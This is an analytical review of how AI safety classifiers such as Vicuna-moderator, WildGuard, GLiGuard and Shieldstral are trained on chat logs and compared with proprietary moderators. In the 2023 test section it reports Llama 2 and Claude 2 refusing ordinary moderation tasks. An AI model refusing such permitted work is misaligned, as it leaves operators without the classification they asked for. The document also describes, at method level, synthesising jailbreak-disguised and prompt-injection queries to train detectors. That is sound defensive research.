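1. Take the 5,000 top-scoring and 1,000 normal messages described above.
2. Have GPT-4 write an explanation for each message, which becomes the text the new model learns to produce.
3. Mix in 3,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users had shared, to make the training data more varied.
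4. Fine-tune Vicuna-7B on the result.

The finished model receives the five-category policy and a message. It writes a brief explanation, then a label in double square brackets so that software can easily find it. In the researchers' example, the message asks how to make a bomb. The model writes that the content promotes dangerous activities that could lead to violence, then gives the label for violence.

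On a test set of messages that OpenAI's service had missed, fine-tuning on logged messages with GPT-4 explanations raised Vicuna-7B's micro-F1 from 0.35 to 0.65. Adding one worked example to the prompt without fine-tuning produced half that gain, for a score of 0.50, and doing both raised the score to 0.70. Zheng and colleagues did not train a second version on messages from another source with the same kind of explanations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the logs.

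Harmful messages outnumber normal ones by five to one in the training set. In the log itself, the moderation service flagged about 3% of user messages, so unflagged messages outnumber flagged ones by about 31 to one. The reversal can make a classifier too ready to flag, because it has learned that most messages are violations. The size of the effect is easiest to calculate in odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p):

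real odds = model's odds × (odds of a violation in traffic / odds of a violation in training)

If a model is well calibrated on the training mixture and assigns a message a 90% probability of being a violation, the odds are 9 in that mixture. In real traffic, the odds would be 9 × 0.032 / 5, or about 0.06, so only about 5% of such messages would be violations. Even at a predicted probability of 99%, only about 39% would be violations.

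This calculation holds only if the harmful and harmless messages in training resemble those in traffic, and here they don't. The harmful examples are the most blatant ones in the log, which could have the opposite effect, because a model trained only on blatant violations may pass borderline ones. Zheng and colleagues did not measure either effect, and their test set had only 25 harmless messages, too few to estimate how often the model would wrongly flag ordinary conversation. The ShareGPT conversations are probably ordinary dialogues with no moderation question attached, in which case they don't restore the balance.

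### Writing a verdict or scoring one

Vicuna-moderator is a generative classifier, which means it writes its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as a chatbot writes a reply. An encoder instead reads the whole message at once and outputs numbers. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of Vicuna-moderator's size.

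GLiGuard's input begins with a list of tasks and their possible labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and then gives the message. A special marker precedes each label. The encoder processes the labels and the message together, so its internal representation of each label depends on what the message contains. A small network turns that representation into a number s. Where several labels can apply at once, as with the model's 14 harm categories, each label's probability is

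p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

and the model assigns every label that reaches 0.5. For the choice between safe and unsafe, the two probabilities must add up to 1, and the model picks the larger.

The encoder is much faster than the generative classifiers. On one graphics processor, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds to classify a 64-token text, while Qwen3Guard-8B, a generative classifier from Alibaba, took 426. At 1,024 tokens, the times were 73 and 486 milliseconds. Much of a generative classifier's delay comes from generating its output. ShieldGemma has 27 billion parameters but needed only 85 milliseconds for the short text because it generates a single "Yes" or "No".

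GLiGuard's speed came with little loss of accuracy on the benchmarks that Zaratiana and colleagues chose. The best comparison is with WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter generative model, because GLiGuard was trained on WildGuard's training set, with extra labels from GPT-4.1. GLiGuard's average F1 was 87.7 on harmful prompts and 82.7 on harmful replies, against 88.0 and 82.4 for WildGuard. But the benchmarks did not include ToxicChat, so these averages provide little evidence of how GLiGuard handles what chatbot users actually type.

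GLiGuard's results also depend on how it combines its answers. By default, it flags a prompt if the safety task returns "unsafe" or if it detects any harm category. Compared with using the safety task alone, this raised F1 from 93.4 to 97.7 on SimpleSafetyTests and from 95.8 to 99.0 on HarmBench, but lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation test set. According to Rao and colleagues' counts, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts contain no harmless items. A classifier can't make a false positive on them, so any rule that flags more prompts will look better there. OpenAI's set, where the default rule lowered F1, has 1,158 harmless prompts.

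Operators can adjust a classifier's threshold when it outputs a score, but having the model write out its reasoning first can make that adjustment less useful. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested a model that reasoned in writing before judging whether content was safe. It caught 76.9% of unsafe items but wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. With the threshold raised so that it flagged only 1% of safe items, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe ones. Measured token by token, the model's confidence climbed steadily towards certainty as it reasoned, including on a ToxicChat message it wrongly flagged. Raising the threshold could therefore no longer separate wrong flags from correct ones.

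*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports the same problem in a model that moderates images and text, where 99.8% of the reasoning version's scores were at zero or one. The scores of a version that gave only a label differed from its actual accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average. Whether Vicuna-moderator has the problem is unknown, because its explanations are much shorter than these models' reasoning and nobody has published its scores.

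An encoder may also stay accurate when trained on the imperfect labels that come with logs. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* found that a small encoder trained only on labels kept a strong F1 after researchers corrupted a large fraction of them. But the injected errors may differ from those of a moderation service, which tends to miss the same kinds of message repeatedly.

An encoder doesn't give an explanation that a human reviewer can read when a user appeals. A generative classifier does, and although its explanation may not be the actual reason for its verdict, it can reveal that the model misread the message. Some developers try to combine the advantages of both designs. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) adds small scoring components to a generative classifier while leaving the classifier's weights unchanged. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand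 Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a model that reasons internally and reconstructs the reasoning as text only on request. Its final output also lists the words or phrases that make a prompt unsafe. Its developers trained one version on ToxicChat, more than three years after that dataset's two weeks of conversations took place in 2023.

### Logged chats against older toxicity datasets

Lin and colleagues made the cleanest measurement of what logged chats add. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small encoder, separately on each of six existing datasets, on all six combined, and on half of ToxicChat. They then tested every version on the other half of ToxicChat, counting only messages that people had read. Each figure below is a percentage averaged over five training runs.

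| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled for hate speech | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 7.9 |
| Film reviews | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jigsaw's online comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| ToxiGen, statements written by GPT-3 | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 80.0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, sentences from the web | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| ConvAbuse, talk with earlier chatbots | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 32.3 |
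| All six combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

Training on all six datasets together gave a lower F1 than training on ConvAbuse or RealToxicityPrompts alone, so a lack of variety doesn't fully explain the older data's weakness. ConvAbuse did best of the six and is the only one that comes from conversations with machines, but it was about 20 points behind ToxicChat.

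The ToxiGen model catches 80% of jailbreaks, but it also flags many harmless messages. Rao and colleagues count 362 harmful messages and 2,491 harmless ones in the human-labelled part of the test set. At the precision and recall in the table, the ToxiGen model would catch about 222 of the harmful messages and wrongly flag about 866 (35%) of the harmless ones. The model trained on ToxicChat would catch about 249 and wrongly flag about 79 (3%).

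The model and the test set stayed the same, so the difference must come from the training data. The experiment was meant to show the effect of training on chatbot prompts, but ToxicChat's training half also shares its test half's labellers, definition of toxicity, source website and two-week collection period. A classifier trained on logs from another chatbot, labelled under another policy, would probably gain less.

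Repeated prompts may also have raised the 83.5% figure. Lin and colleagues split the messages at random and don't list removing duplicates among their preparation steps. The test half has only about 90 jailbreaks, so a few popular templates that appeared in both halves could account for much of that figure.

In January 2024 the ToxicChat team trained a larger model, T5-large, on the dataset. T5 encodes the whole message and then generates a word, "positive" for toxic or "negative" for harmless. LMSYS's *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card* reports a precision of 79.8%, a recall of 84.8% and an F1 of 82.2, ten points above the RoBERTa model's. It also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.885. This measure covers every possible threshold, so the model evidently provides usable scores even though its output is a word. The team tested the model on the January 2024 release of ToxicChat,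 so part of the ten-point gain may come from changes in the data rather than the larger model.

### Two per cent of the training set

WildGuard tests how much logs matter when a developer already has plenty of other data. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, on 86,759 items, which took about five hours on four graphics processors. Their figures for each source add up as follows.

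| Source | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic requests disguised with jailbreak tactics | 40,356 | 46.5% |
| Plain synthetic requests | 31,523 | 36.3% |
| Prompts written by people for safety datasets | 9,491 | 10.9% |
| Difficult replies written by GPT-4, with their prompts | 3,501 | 4.0% |
| Logged prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat | 1,888 | 2.2% |

The researchers then ran an ablation, retraining the model several times and leaving out one source each time. The scores are F1 for detecting harmful prompts.

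| Training set | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 70.8 | 98.9 | 88.9 |
| Without disguised synthetic requests | 71.1 | 86.7 | 84.4 |
| Without plain synthetic requests | 75.3 | 79.3 | 89.8 |
| Without prompts written by people | 71.5 | 99.4 | 86.8 |
| Without logged prompts | 60.5 | 100.0 | 88.7 |

Leaving out the logged prompts, the smallest of the five sources, lowered the score by 10.3 points on ToxicChat but by only 0.2 on WildGuardTest. None of the other three ablations lowered the ToxicChat score. Almost all of the drop that Rao and colleagues report on public benchmarks without the logs is on ToxicChat. The average on the other four public prompt benchmarks is about 90 with or without them.

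The result is unlikely to be due to chance, because ToxicChat scores ranged only from 70.8 to 73.8 when the researchers kept the data and replaced Mistral with other base models. The 4.5-point improvement from leaving out plain synthetic requests is closer in size to that 3-point spread and harder to interpret. Those requests may teach the classifier a stricter definition of harm than ToxicChat's annotators used, but they clearly help with the direct requests in HarmBench.

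The WildGuardTest score hardly changed because the test contains no logged messages. Its prompts come from the same synthetic pipeline as most of the training data, so a developer who tested only on WildGuardTest would conclude that the logs add almost nothing. The ToxicChat score, however, may overstate the logs' value. LMSYS-Chat-1M and ToxicChat overlap in time and source, so some of the 1,888 prompts may be copies or near-copies of test messages.

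The ablation also leaves some of the logs' influence in place. The jailbreak tactics in the disguised requests came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. GPT-4 extracted them from potentially harmful prompts that OpenAI's service had flagged, and each disguised request combines two to seven of them. The version "without logged prompts" was therefore still trained on tens of thousands of items built with real users' tactics. Removing those items lowered the score on the jailbreak part of WildGuardTest by 8.4 points, but that drop reflects the loss of both the tactics and the synthetic requests they disguise.

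The experiment also does not show how the logged prompts helped. Accurate labels are an unlikely explanation, because the labels came from OpenAI's service, which itself scored only 25.4 on ToxicChat. The 944 harmless prompts may have reduced false alarms by teaching the model what ordinary chatbot use looks like, including pasted code and clumsy phrasing. Alternatively, the 944 harmful prompts may have helped it recognise violations in users' own wording. The two explanations would lead a developer to collect different data. Precision and recall would help to distinguish them, but Rao and colleagues report only F1.

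Lin and colleagues trained a small encoder on about 5,000 ToxicChat messages, and it scored 72.1 on ToxicChat. This was slightly higher than the score of WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 17 times as many items, though the two may have been tested on different releases of the test set. The encoder was trained on ToxicChat's own labels, whereas WildGuard followed a different definition of harm. An operator with its own logs and policy is closer to Lin and colleagues' situation. Neither team varied the amount of training data, so how many logged messages such an operator needs is an open question.

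### Prompt, reply, exchange or conversation

The experiments so far mostly classify a single message. Lin and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot's reply helps. It could, because a refusal suggests that the request was bad. They trained RoBERTa on the prompt alone, the reply alone, and the two joined.

| Input | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 72.1 | 83.5% |
| Reply | 63.3 | 54.4% |
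| Prompt and reply | 72.6 | 82.8% |

Adding the reply raised F1 by half a point, less than the variation between training runs. Every label recorded whether the *user's message* was toxic, so the experiment doesn't test whether a classifier needs the prompt to decide if a reply is harmful.

The prompt can make a big difference to how a reply should be classified. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, replaces a separate input check with an "exchange classifier" that keeps evaluating the reply in the context of the prompt. If a user told the chatbot to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with code words, the reply would look innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt.

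WildGuard takes a prompt, with or without a reply, and classifies prompt harm, reply harm and refusal together. On public benchmarks for harmful replies, the model trained on all three tasks averaged 82.4, while one trained only on reply harm averaged 76.4. WildGuard's training set includes logged prompts, but all its replies are synthetic, so the ablation can't measure what logged replies would add.

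Some messages make no sense without the earlier conversation. "Yes, now the second part" could follow a request for a recipe or for bomb-making instructions. Lin and colleagues avoided such cases by using only opening messages and dropping any with fewer than three words. When they announced the dataset in October 2023, they planned to extend it to whole conversations.

Reading whole conversations is expensive, because a classifier that checks every turn has to reread everything before it. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, proposes keeping only the user's messages and presenting them as one list. If a conversation has n turns, with U tokens in each user message and R in each reply, training on the conversation as it stood after every turn requires

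(U + R) × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens, while the compressed version requires about nU. With ten turns and 100 tokens per message, that is 11,000 tokens against 1,000. Kim's headline saving, a factor of 93, also counts the cost of having a chatbot generate replies for attack scripts that lack them. Conversation logs already contain the replies, so the saving for a developer who uses logs would be closer to 50, going by Kim's token counts.

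Kim trained three existing classifiers on 779 long conversations, about half of them attacks, and tested them on SafeDialBench, a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. The table shows the percentage of attacks each classifier caught when given the full conversation and when given the user's messages in three compressed layouts. The compressed layouts reduced the number of tokens read at test time by about 95%.

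| Classifier | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 75.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
| Nemotron | 99.0 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 | 93.8 | 33.6 | 30.6 |

Kim emphasises that Qwen3Guard's recall improved from 54.9% to 93.8%. The same classifier caught only 33.6% when numbers replaced the bullets, although the messages themselves were unchanged. A result that depends so much on punctuation may not carry over to other data. The improvement was also measured with a different set of random seeds than the other results. And since the comparison reports only recall, a classifier could do well by flagging almost everything. Kim measured false positives only for LlamaGuard, which flagged one or two of the 93 harmless conversations in a separate set.

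Dropping the replies also means the classifier can't detect whether the chatbot refused or started to comply, as Kim acknowledges. It would save little on most logged conversations, because those in LMSYS-Chat-1M average two turns, while Kim trained only on conversations with at least eight user messages.

### Growing a training set from a few hundred queries

A company with a new product may have some logs but almost no violations in them. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes how JPMorgan Chase dealt with this for two internal tools, a search engine for financial reports and a chatbot that answers questions about cash management. The search engine needed a classifier for prompt injections, which are instructions meant to make a model ignore its rules. The chatbot needed one for off-topic questions. Lakara and colleagues took only harmless queries from their logs, 500 for the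 search engine and 250 for the chatbot, and generated all the harmful ones, whereas Vicuna-moderator's developers had searched a log for harmful messages.

The method uses language models in three roles. A generator receives the harmless queries and a written definition of the violation, and writes violating queries in the same style. A discriminator receives one real and one synthetic query, predicts which is synthetic, and explains its prediction. An optimizer uses those explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions so that the next batch has fewer signs of being synthetic. The cycle repeats until further changes stop helping.

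The synthetic examples need to be realistic because every harmful training example is synthetic and every harmless one is real. A classifier could score perfectly in training by learning to recognise machine-written text, without learning anything about violations. The discriminator was supposed to pick out the synthetic query, but it began to pick out the harmful one when the researchers let its instructions evolve too, so they kept its instructions fixed.

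Lakara and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B, a small generative model from Google, on the results. They tested it on real queries that people had labelled, 581 for prompt injection and 200 for off-topic questions. The scores are macro-F1 over two classes, safe and unsafe.

| Training data | Prompt injection | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Synthetic queries from a single pass | 0.86 | 0.45 |
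| Synthetic queries after refinement | 0.92 | 0.66 |

The untrained model scores the same as a classifier that passes every query. Refinement improved both classifiers, and the refined versions also beat a prompted GPT-5.2. But the off-topic classifier is still weak. Its accuracy was 76%, slightly below the 77% it would have scored by passing every query. It is probably harder to define in writing what is off-topic for a cash-management chatbot than what is an attack, and the generator had no real off-topic questions to imitate.

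Fence compares refined and single-pass versions that used the same real queries, so it measures the effect of refinement and not of the logs. *BARRED* (2026) trains classifiers entirely on synthetic data, starting from a written policy and a handful of unlabelled examples. It reports that these small models were more accurate than much larger general ones. If that holds for ordinary chatbot traffic, a developer might need only a few logged messages for training. They would still need many more to test the classifier, since synthetic test data can miss the kind of failure that WildGuard showed on ToxicChat.

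## Testing whether it matches a proprietary system

The claim that Vicuna-moderator matches GPT-4 is based on a test of about 110 messages. Most later comparisons are much larger, but they use different policies and different versions of the same test sets, and some include no proprietary system.

### The 2023 test

Zheng and colleagues hand-labelled toxic messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M that version 005 of OpenAI's moderation service had not flagged. A message could have several labels, and each of the five categories had about 20 messages. They gave the general models and Vicuna-moderator the written policy, once without a worked example (zero-shot) and once with one (one-shot). The scores are micro-F1.

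| System | Zero-shot | One-shot | Change with the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| Vicuna-moderator-7B | 0.65 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.45 | 0.64 | +0.19 |
| OpenAI's moderation service, version 006 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Vicuna-7B, before fine-tuning | 0.35 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| Claude 2 | 0.32 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.00 | 0.01 | +0.01 |

The size of the test set is unclear. The paper first describes a selection of 110 toxic messages, then a set that includes 25 non-toxic ones. Either 85 of the 110 are toxic, or there are 135 messages in all. Both readings fit the figure of "approximately 20" per category.

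Vicuna-moderator matches GPT-4 only in the one-shot setting, where the prompt includes a worked example. Without the example, it scores 0.06 lower than GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues did not tune the example extensively. Adding it raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.45 to 0.64, so a different example might have changed the ranking.

A test this small cannot settle the question anyway. Treating F1 as a proportion of 110 messages gives a standard error of

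√(0.70 × 0.30 / 110) ≈ 0.044

and a 95% interval of about ±0.09, which puts Vicuna-moderator's one-shot score anywhere from 0.61 to 0.79. If the two models had been scored on separate sets of this size, the interval for the difference between them would be about ±0.12. The one-shot result is therefore compatible with Vicuna-moderator being 0.11 worse than GPT-4 or 0.13 better.

That estimate is rough because F1 is not really a proportion. Its denominator depends on how many labels the model assigns, and one message can contribute several errors. The two models also classify the same messages, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores. A paired bootstrap deals with both problems. The researcher randomly draws 110 messages from the original 110, putting each back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate both models' F1 on that draw, record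 the difference, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Pairing can make the interval much narrower. For plain accuracy, let b be the number of messages that only one model gets right, c the number that only the other gets right, and n the total. The standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If two models differ on ten messages, with one right on six and the other right on four, their scores differ by 1.8 percentage points, with an interval of ±5.6 points. If they differ on 40 messages, split 21 to 19, the difference is the same but the interval is ±11.3 points. A reader who has only the two scores cannot tell which case applies. Zheng and colleagues report no intervals.

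The choice of messages also put OpenAI's service at a disadvantage. The researchers took the toxic messages from those that version 005 had missed, so that version would have scored zero. They tested its successor, version 006, which OpenAI had introduced on August 25, 2023. Its score of 0.36 corresponds to a recall of about 22% if all its flags were correct. That may be reasonable for messages its predecessor had missed, but it doesn't show how well the service handled violations in general.

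Testing only on messages that the proprietary service missed can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical log with 1,000 violations, the service catches 800 and a new classifier catches 700, including 600 of the service's 800. The classifier therefore catches 100 of the 200 violations that the service missed. On those 200, the classifier's recall is 50% and the service's is zero, although the service has higher recall on the full log (80% versus 70%).

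Refusals lowered the scores for Llama 2 and Claude 2. Llama 2 refused nearly every moderation task, and Claude 2 refused some. The lower scores are fair for an operator choosing a working moderator, since a refusal leaves the message unclassified, but they reveal little about whether Claude 2 could recognise the violations. Reporting the share of refusals separately would have helped.

The lead over version 006 is 0.29, which is too large to be chance, so a small model trained on logs could find many violations that OpenAI's service tended to miss. But 110 messages were too few to reveal a moderate difference between the model and GPT-4, so the test doesn't establish that the model was as good.

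### WildGuard against GPT-4

Rao and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in 2024, using a GPT-4 version from that January. They tried several prompts and kept the best one. The table gives F1 by task, with WildGuardTest split into plain prompts and prompts written as jailbreaks.

| Task | Test set | WildGuard | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm | ToxicChat | 70.8 | 68.3 | +2.5 |
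| | OpenAI's moderation set | 72.1 | 70.5 | +1.6 |
| | Aegis | 89.4 | 84.4 | +5.0 |
| | SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| | HarmBench | 98.9 | 100 | −1.1 |
| | WildGuardTest, plain | 91.7 | 93.4 | −1.7 |
| | WildGuardTest, jailbreaks | 85.5 | 81.6 | +3.9 |
| Reply harm | HarmBench | 86.3 | 86.1 | +0.2 |
| | SafeRLHF | 64.2 | 67.9 | −3.7 |
| | BeaverTails | 84.4 | 86.1 | −1.7 |
| | XSTest | 94.7 | 91.3 | +3.4 |
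| | WildGuardTest, plain | 81.5 | 81.3 | +0.2 |
| | WildGuardTest, jailbreaks | 68.4 | 73.6 | −5.2 |
| Refusal | XSTest | 92.8 | 98.1 | −5.3 |
| | WildGuardTest, plain | 88.6 | 93.5 | −4.9 |
| | WildGuardTest, jailbreaks | 88.5 | 91.4 | −2.9 |

WildGuard is ahead of GPT-4 in seven rows and behind in nine. Its strength is judging prompts, while GPT-4 is better at recognising refusals and judging replies to jailbreaks. An operator would therefore have had less reason to switch to WildGuard for checking a chatbot's replies than for screening requests.

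For reply harm, Rao and colleagues report averages over the four public test sets of 82.4 for WildGuard and 82.0 for GPT-4. But GPT-4's four scores in the table average 82.9, so GPT-4 was slightly ahead unless one of those scores is itself a misprint.

Many of the gaps are small compared with the sampling error. WildGuardTest has about 1,725 items, so the difference between two scores has an uncertainty interval of roughly two points. WildGuard's overall lead on the test's prompts (88.9 to 87.9) is within that interval, but its deficit on refusals (88.6 to 92.4) is not.

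Both models also had an advantage on WildGuardTest. WildGuard's training data came largely from the same synthetic pipeline as the test. The researchers checked the test labels by running GPT-4 on the test set and inspecting the items where it disagreed with the annotators. This could correct labels that wrongly counted against GPT-4, but not mistakes that GPT-4 and the annotators shared.

A classifier's score can depend heavily on whose policy the test follows. OpenAI's moderation service scored 79.0 on OpenAI's own moderation set, ahead of both WildGuard and GPT-4, but only 12.1 on WildGuardTest prompts. WildGuardTest counts misinformation as harmful, for example, while the service has no category for it. Despite the low score, the service could still have been useful to an operator who only needed OpenAI's categories.

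The 2023 and 2024 comparisons are both out of date. GPT-4 scored 68.3 on ToxicChat in Rao and colleagues' test, whereas OpenAI reports 81.0 for gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model it was using in 2025. The two tests used different prompts and possibly different releases of the test set, but WildGuard, which narrowly beat GPT-4, would trail the newer model by ten points.

### OpenAI's open and internal models

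The 81.0 comes from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), which is unusual because it includes scores for Safety Reasoner, the internal system that outsiders cannot test. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are open-weight, have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and use the same approach of reasoning from a written policy. OpenAI fine-tuned them from its general gpt-oss models.

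| Model | Access | Several policies at once (accuracy) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Open weights | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Open weights | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | Internal | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | Closed | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open weights | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
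| gpt-oss-20b | Open weights | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

On the two public sets, the open safeguard models score the same as the internal system or within two points of it. The two-point gap on ToxicChat is not strong evidence of a difference, because the human-labelled part of the test set has only 362 toxic messages. Treating F1 as a proportion of those messages gives an interval of about ±4 points for each score.

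The gap is wider in the internal test, where a model receives several policies at once and gets credit for an item only if its verdict is correct under all of them. This scoring makes the percentages look low. With five policies and independent errors, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy, and Safety Reasoner's 52.2% to about 88%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so these figures are only illustrations. For an operator with many rules, the chance of being right under all of them may matter more than accuracy on each.

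OpenAI partly tailored its models' instructions to the public test sets. For its 2022 set, it supplied its current internal policies and adapted one of them to account for later changes. For ToxicChat, it wrote a short prompt based on some of those policies. A different prompt could change the scores by as much as the models' scores differ from each other.

None of these models is a small classifier trained on public chat logs, but ToxicChat allows an indirect comparison with one. The paper reports an F1 of 82.2 for its T5-large classifier, which has under a billion parameters. Safety Reasoner scored slightly lower, at 81.3. The T5 classifier was trained on about 5,000 messages with the same source and labelling method as the test set, whereas OpenAI's models were given only a short prompt. The two evaluations may also have used different releases of the data. With such similar training data,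 a small classifier trained on logs appears to have matched a leading company's internal system on this test.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard when it reasons directly from a policy, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. It gives no scores for such classifiers. In its announcement of the models, OpenAI recommends the reasoning approach when developers have too few samples to train a good classifier for each risk, or when a policy has to change quickly.

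Comparisons with newer closed models are narrower. JPMorgan Chase's two small classifiers, described above, beat a prompted GPT-5.2, but only at detecting prompt injections and off-topic questions in two internal tools. This result supports training a classifier for a specific job, but it doesn't show that a small general moderator would match GPT-5.2 on other moderation tasks, or match the strongest closed models of late 2026.

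### Comparisons by outside testers

Artificial Analysis, working with NVIDIA, ran a wide range of classifiers on the same 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous. The only closed system was omni-moderation, the model behind OpenAI's moderation service. The comparison included NVIDIA's own classifiers, but Artificial Analysis states that it carried out the analysis independently. It published every prompt and reported recall and specificity as well as F1.

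The headline score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the three sets. This prevents ToxicChat from dominating, but it gives each XSTest prompt about 11 times the weight of a ToxicChat message. A classifier tuned to avoid false alarms on dangerous-sounding questions could rank higher without handling real traffic any better.

The policies differed too. Omni-moderation and several others applied their built-in rules, whereas Artificial Analysis wrote a broad policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and used it unchanged on all three datasets. Where a dataset's annotators applied stricter rules than this policy, gpt-oss-safeguard would score lower for following it.

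Even "F1 on ToxicChat" can refer to different tests. Artificial Analysis used 5,083 messages, while Mistral used 2,853 to test its own classifier. The smaller figure matches the number of messages that people read. The other 2,230 were labeled harmless because Perspective API gave them low scores, so if a classifier correctly flags one as a violation, that counts as a false positive.

Including messages nobody read in the test set can matter as much as the choice of classifier. Suppose a classifier catches 290 of the 362 toxic messages and wrongly flags 75 others, for an F1 of 79.8. If it also flags 1% of the 2,230 unread messages, that adds 22 false positives and lowers its F1 to 77.4. The drop is larger than the gap between OpenAI's open safeguard models and its internal one.

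*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open classifiers on 79,331 items. One of them, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, caught only 24.9% of the unsafe items, for an F1 of 38. OpenAI had reported an F1 of 79.9 for the same model on ToxicChat.

The labels probably explain much of this. About 85% of the items are sentences from the web, which count as unsafe if any of seven Perspective scores exceeds 0.5. The test therefore mostly measures agreement with Perspective, and it treats profanity as a safety violation. The model caught 8.6% of the profanity but 61.3% of the material on suicide and self-harm. An operator that allows swearing would therefore learn little from the overall score. But the labels can't explain all the misses, since the model also caught only 36.5% of the violent items.

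### Shieldstral

Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 4, 2026) presents a three-billion-parameter classifier that anyone can download. It receives an instruction about strictness, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the content to judge. It then scores the content between 0 and 1 by comparing how likely "yes" and "no" are as its next word.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 84.9 on text for its model, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The paper compares the model only with open systems, so it doesn't directly test whether the model matches a proprietary one. The result also comes from the model's own developer.

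ToxicChat allows an indirect comparison with the proprietary systems. Mistral's model documentation, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, reports ToxicChat scores of 84.1 for Shieldstral and 79.8 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. OpenAI had reported almost the same score, 79.9, for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. If the two companies' tests were as similar as this suggests, Shieldstral would score about three points higher than OpenAI's Safety Reasoner. But with 362 toxic messages, an unpaired interval for that difference extends more than five points in each direction.

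Mistral states that it kept all evaluation samples out of the training data. This prevents the classifier from memorising those exact items. The training data could still contain near-copies, and the classifier could still have an advantage from training on other messages from the same source, labelled by the same people.

### Three meanings of "match"

When researchers say that two systems match, they usually mean that their average scores are equal. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b have equal averages, but Mistral reports that Shieldstral was 12 points ahead on the replies in Aegis v2 and 13.6 points behind on a multilingual set of toxic prompts. An operator who needed a classifier for only one of those tasks would not consider the two equal.

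Easy tests also produce equal scores. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* reports that a small classifier performed about as well as a much larger reasoning model, and suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy to reward reasoning or that moderation may not need it. When WildGuard and GPT-4 both score about 99 or 100 on HarmBench prompts, the scores can't show whether the two systems are equally good or would differ on harder material.

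An operator replacing a closed service may care more about whether the new classifier makes the same decision on each message than whether it gets the same score. Equal scores don't guarantee this. For example, if two classifiers each catch 80 of the 100 violations in a set of 1,000 messages and wrongly flag 20 harmless ones, both have an F1 of 0.80. But if they miss different violations and wrongly flag different harmless messages, they disagree on 80 messages, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.56. After the switch, 20 violations that the old service caught would get through, and 20 harmless messages that it allowed would be blocked.

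Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a perfect copy of a proprietary system would repeat all its mistakes. Where the systems disagree, someone has to read the messages to find out which is right. Disagreement can even be useful. In this example, flagging every message that either classifier flags would catch all 100 violations, but would also raise 40 false alarms.

The third meaning is equal performance after the policy changes, and Shieldstral's development provides good evidence that this is separate from the others. Calvi and colleagues trained one version on public safety datasets and another on the same datasets plus synthetic examples covering closely related categories of harm. They tested each version on validation data from Aegis v2, a conventional benchmark, and on a new set of categories unlike those in training.

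| Training data | Aegis v2 (F1) | New categories (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 88.5 | 61.1 |
| Public datasets and synthetic examples | 87.1 | 84.4 |

A developer who looked only at Aegis v2 would choose the first version, which scores slightly higher on it. Under the new categories, that version is 23 points worse. It caught only 46% of the violations, and its F1 was lower than the roughly 77 that a classifier would get by flagging everything.

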